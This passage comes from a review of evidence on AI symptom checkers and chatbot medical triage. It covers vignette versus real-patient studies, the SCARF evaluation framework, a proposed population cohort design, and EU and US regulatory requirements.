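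The study also covers only ten scenarios, mostly of common conditions, and the models it tested are now more than two years old. Newer models may ask better questions, but their users might not make better decisions, since some errors occurred after the model had already given the right answer.

### Patients with their own symptoms

Studies of people who are actually ill tend to recruit them in clinics and hospitals. From earlier reviews, Donner-Banzhoff and colleagues identified nine symptom checker studies that did not use vignettes and were not limited to a particular topic. Seven of these recruited patients at health care facilities.

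In a Swiss trial, one of the largest studies of this kind, Meer and colleagues had 2,543 patients at a hospital in Baden use a symptom checker. Three successive panels of physicians then assessed how urgent each case was. The researchers concluded that the checker avoided potentially hazardous under-triage, and it over-triaged 17.7% of patients. Meer works for the company that makes the checker. Like other hospital results, these can't show what the checker would advise for someone who was wrongly inclined to stay at home.

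Another program, the German SmED-Kontakt+, matched the treating physicians' view of when and where a patient needed care in only 19% of cases. It rated 66% of cases as more urgent than the physicians did and 14% as less urgent. Agreement may be this low partly because the physicians, unlike the program, had examination findings.

Google's chatbot, a language model, took medical histories from 98 real patients of a Boston clinic up to five days before their appointments, while physicians watched every conversation. The physicians never had to stop a conversation for the safety reasons they had set in advance, but they corrected or added to up to six conversations, according to Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026). In more than half of cases, the chatbot's suggestions included the diagnosis that doctors eventually confirmed, according to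 Hits Radio's *Study says AI chatbots could safely help diagnose patients before GPs*.

The absence of safety stops in 98 conversations is encouraging, but the true rate could still be as high as 3%. The study had no comparison group, took place at a single hospital and had funding from Google's parent company. It also barely tested triage, because every patient already had an appointment and probably few had emergencies.

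When the AI advises a nurse, researchers can measure its effect on real triage decisions with less risk to patients. Taylor and colleagues evaluated such a tool in an emergency department. Cheng (2026) reports in *Emergency department triaging decisions supported by artificial intelligence (AI)* that nurses using the tool more accurately identified patients who needed critical care, and that patients moved through the department faster. Because these results come from nurses and the tool working together, they are weak evidence of what the tool would do for a person at home, with nobody to overrule it.

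Cotte and colleagues (2026) looked more directly at what people do after they get advice, which is what matters for self-triage. They compared patients' intentions and the care they actually sought after using an AI symptom-assessment platform. Cheng reports in *Artificial intelligence (AI)-supported symptom self-assessment* (2026) that the patients became less uncertain and used health care more appropriately.

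This seems to contradict Bean and colleagues, but Cotte's patients had their own symptoms and used a platform designed to assess them, whereas Bean's participants were given invented symptoms and used a general chatbot. A dedicated platform usually asks a series of set questions, which may prevent many of the omissions that Bean and colleagues found. Changes over time can also have causes other than the tool. Worry often subsides as symptoms do, for example, and only a control group can separate such changes from the tool's effect. Cotte has worked for Ada Health, a maker of symptom checkers, and *Safety of Triage Self-assessment Using a Symptom Assessment App for Walk-in Patients*, an earlier study of emergency patients, lists the company among her affiliations.

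Nobody appears to have published a randomised trial yet in which a language model advises people at home about new symptoms and researchers follow what happens to them.

### Do tidy vignettes give a lower bound?

Without such a trial, many people extrapolate from vignettes. They argue that if a model makes mistakes with clear, complete descriptions, it must make at least as many with the confused and partial messages of real users. Ramaswamy and colleagues used this argument when they called their test of ChatGPT Health conservative.

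In one study, an OpenAI model outperformed physicians on real emergency cases. *Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care* (2026) points out that even the "limited information" the model received at triage came from notes physicians had written, not from a patient who didn't know which details mattered. Ranji similarly considers models potentially unsafe when the data are unstructured or incomplete.

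OpenAI's objection to the ChatGPT Health test suggests instead that the model might do better with real users, since a model that can ask follow-up questions may recover what the user left out. Other critics accept that real patients misreport symptoms as well as omit them, but argue that a conversation changes so many things at once that under-triage could rise or fall.

Whether the error rate on vignettes is a lower bound depends on which real-world error rate it is compared with. If it is the rate at which people choose the wrong level of care, the trial by Bean and colleagues supports the argument. The models alone were wrong in 43.7% of responses on average, and people who used them were wrong about 57% of the time. But people without a model were wrong about as often, so the extra errors can't be counted as harm caused by the models. A model can give many people bad advice and still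 leave them no worse off than an internet search would.

Missing facts clearly can make the model's own advice worse. In Auger and Scott's test, GPT-5.2's unsafe advice on headache emergencies rose sixfold as the transcripts got shorter. Most simulated patients are also easier for the model to deal with than real ones would be. In the study by Heerschap and colleagues, the simulated patient that answered GPT-5.2's questions expressed uncertainty in only 0.8% of its replies, and the researchers describe it as cooperative and articulate.

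But the effect may not go in the same direction for every kind of error. If a vague message makes a model more cautious, over-triage rises and under-triage falls, so a tidy vignette would overstate the share of emergencies the model misses. In the RepVig study, symptom checkers did better on real patients' posts than on textbook cases. Peabody's doctors made more mistakes on paper than with actors, so written cases are not always the easier test.

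The argument fails most clearly when it is extended from individual cases to a rate among all patients. Suppose that a model misses 40% of unusual emergencies and 4% of textbook ones when the descriptions are tidy, and 60% and 10% when they are messy. Suppose also that the test contains only tidy descriptions of unusual emergencies, while real patients' descriptions are messy and four in five of their emergencies are textbook ones. The model would miss 40% of emergencies in the test but only 20% among real patients, even though messy descriptions make both kinds of case harder.

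The ChatGPT Health test's 52% under-triage rate leaves out the four textbook emergencies, so it is not a lower bound on how often the product misses emergencies. Still, a model that tells a patient with clearly described asthma to wait will probably make the same mistake with many similar patients who describe their symptoms less clearly. Even this needs testing, because a patient who writes only "I can't breathe" may get the right answer.

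### From vignettes to a trial

Kopka and Feufel treat vignettes as the first stage of a longer process. Under their Symptom Checker Accuracy Reporting Framework (SCARF), testers first define who will use the tool and for what decision. They then assemble representative cases, such as those from RepVig, and have at least two people enter each one. If those people get different advice, the most common answer counts.

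Developers can improve a tool and repeat this stage as often as they like. Researchers then test whether the best tools help laypeople make better decisions. Tools that pass this test enter a clinical trial with real patients, which Kopka and Feufel want to run in three phases, like a drug trial. The early stage is meant to save money by keeping poor tools out of expensive trials.

This saving depends on vignette scores predicting which tools will help users, which they did not do in the trial by Bean and colleagues. The three models alone scored between 48.8% and 64.7% on level of care, but none of the groups using them did significantly better than the control group. A developer who had picked GPT-4o for its higher score would have gained little. Three models and ten scenarios are too few to settle the question, and vignettes may still be good for rejecting tools, since there is little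 reason to try a model on patients if it misses a stroke in a complete description.

Donner-Banzhoff and colleagues are stricter. They accept vignettes, routine records and studies in clinics as "bench testing" that can help developers improve a product, but not as confirmation that it is accurate.

1. Researchers recruit people from the general population before they fall ill.
2. Participants record every episode of symptoms over a set period and use the symptom checker, even if they never see a doctor.
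3. Researchers follow up each episode to find out how the illness developed and what treatment the person received.
4. A panel of clinicians reviews this information and decides what the diagnosis was and what care would have been appropriate.

Researchers must recruit people in advance, because a clinic's sample leaves out everyone who stays at home, both those who recover and those who should have sought care. Two earlier studies recruited from the general population, with 3,812 and 4,456 participants, but in each, the researchers checked the diagnosis or the need for care for fewer than 200 people.

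The proposal would be hard to carry out, partly because it requires 62,000 episodes. Researchers could save effort by following up only a random tenth of the people whom the program advised to stay at home. But if those people included 31 of the 310 with life-threatening illnesses, the researchers would expect to find only about three of the 31. A study this large would also take a long time, and because developers replace language models within months, the panel's verdict might apply to a model no longer in use.

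Knowing the outcome could also bias the panel, as with any reference standard based on later events. Panels can allow for this only if they first decide what was reasonable given the information the person had at the time, and then look at the outcome.

Such a study may be hard to justify for some products. Earlier research found that some symptom checkers recommended professional care in about 85% of episodes. Suppose that 20% of users need such care and the checker refers 90% of them. These correct referrals account for 18 of the 85 percentage points, and the other 67 are referrals of people who don't need professional care. Since those people make up 80% of users, the checker refers 84% of them unnecessarily and correctly reassures only 16%. Donner-Banzhoff and colleagues acknowledge that a funder might reasonably ask whether a costly trial of such a product is worthwhile.

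Kopka and Feufel would not claim that a good vignette score proves a tool safe, so they disagree with Donner-Banzhoff and colleagues less about vignettes than about what should follow them. A clinical trial that recruited patients in an emergency department could satisfy the last stage of SCARF as Kopka and Feufel describe it. Donner-Banzhoff and colleagues would reject such a trial because its patients had already made the decision that the tool is supposed to help with.

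### What regulators require

Regulators currently ask for much less than this. Symptom checkers count as low-risk medical devices, according to Donner-Banzhoff and colleagues. For high-risk devices, the European Union's Medical Device Regulation requires clinical investigations, which are studies of the device in people. These studies must include enough observations to support their conclusions, measure clinically relevant outcomes, and take place in an environment "representative of the intended normal conditions of use".

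A vignette test could not meet these conditions because it includes no patients. A hospital study might not meet them either, because people use symptom checkers at home. Donner-Banzhoff and colleagues believe that their own design would satisfy the regulation. They suggest that symptom checkers might belong in a higher risk class because people use them without a professional present. They would accept looser requirements for tools that staff supervise, such as software for booking appointments by urgency.

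The United States is more lenient. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) exercises "enforcement discretion" over symptom checkers, meaning it generally chooses not to enforce its medical device requirements against them. In the European Union, the Artificial Intelligence Act also applies to devices based on language models, but Donner-Banzhoff and colleagues note that officials have yet to settle how to regulate AI in medical devices.

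Stricter monitoring after release could not easily make up for weak evidence beforehand. If ten people report that a chatbot told them to wait during a heart attack, calculating an error rate still requires knowing how many other users had heart attacks and got the right advice. Finding that out would mean registering users in advance and following them up, which is most of the work of the trial the maker avoided.
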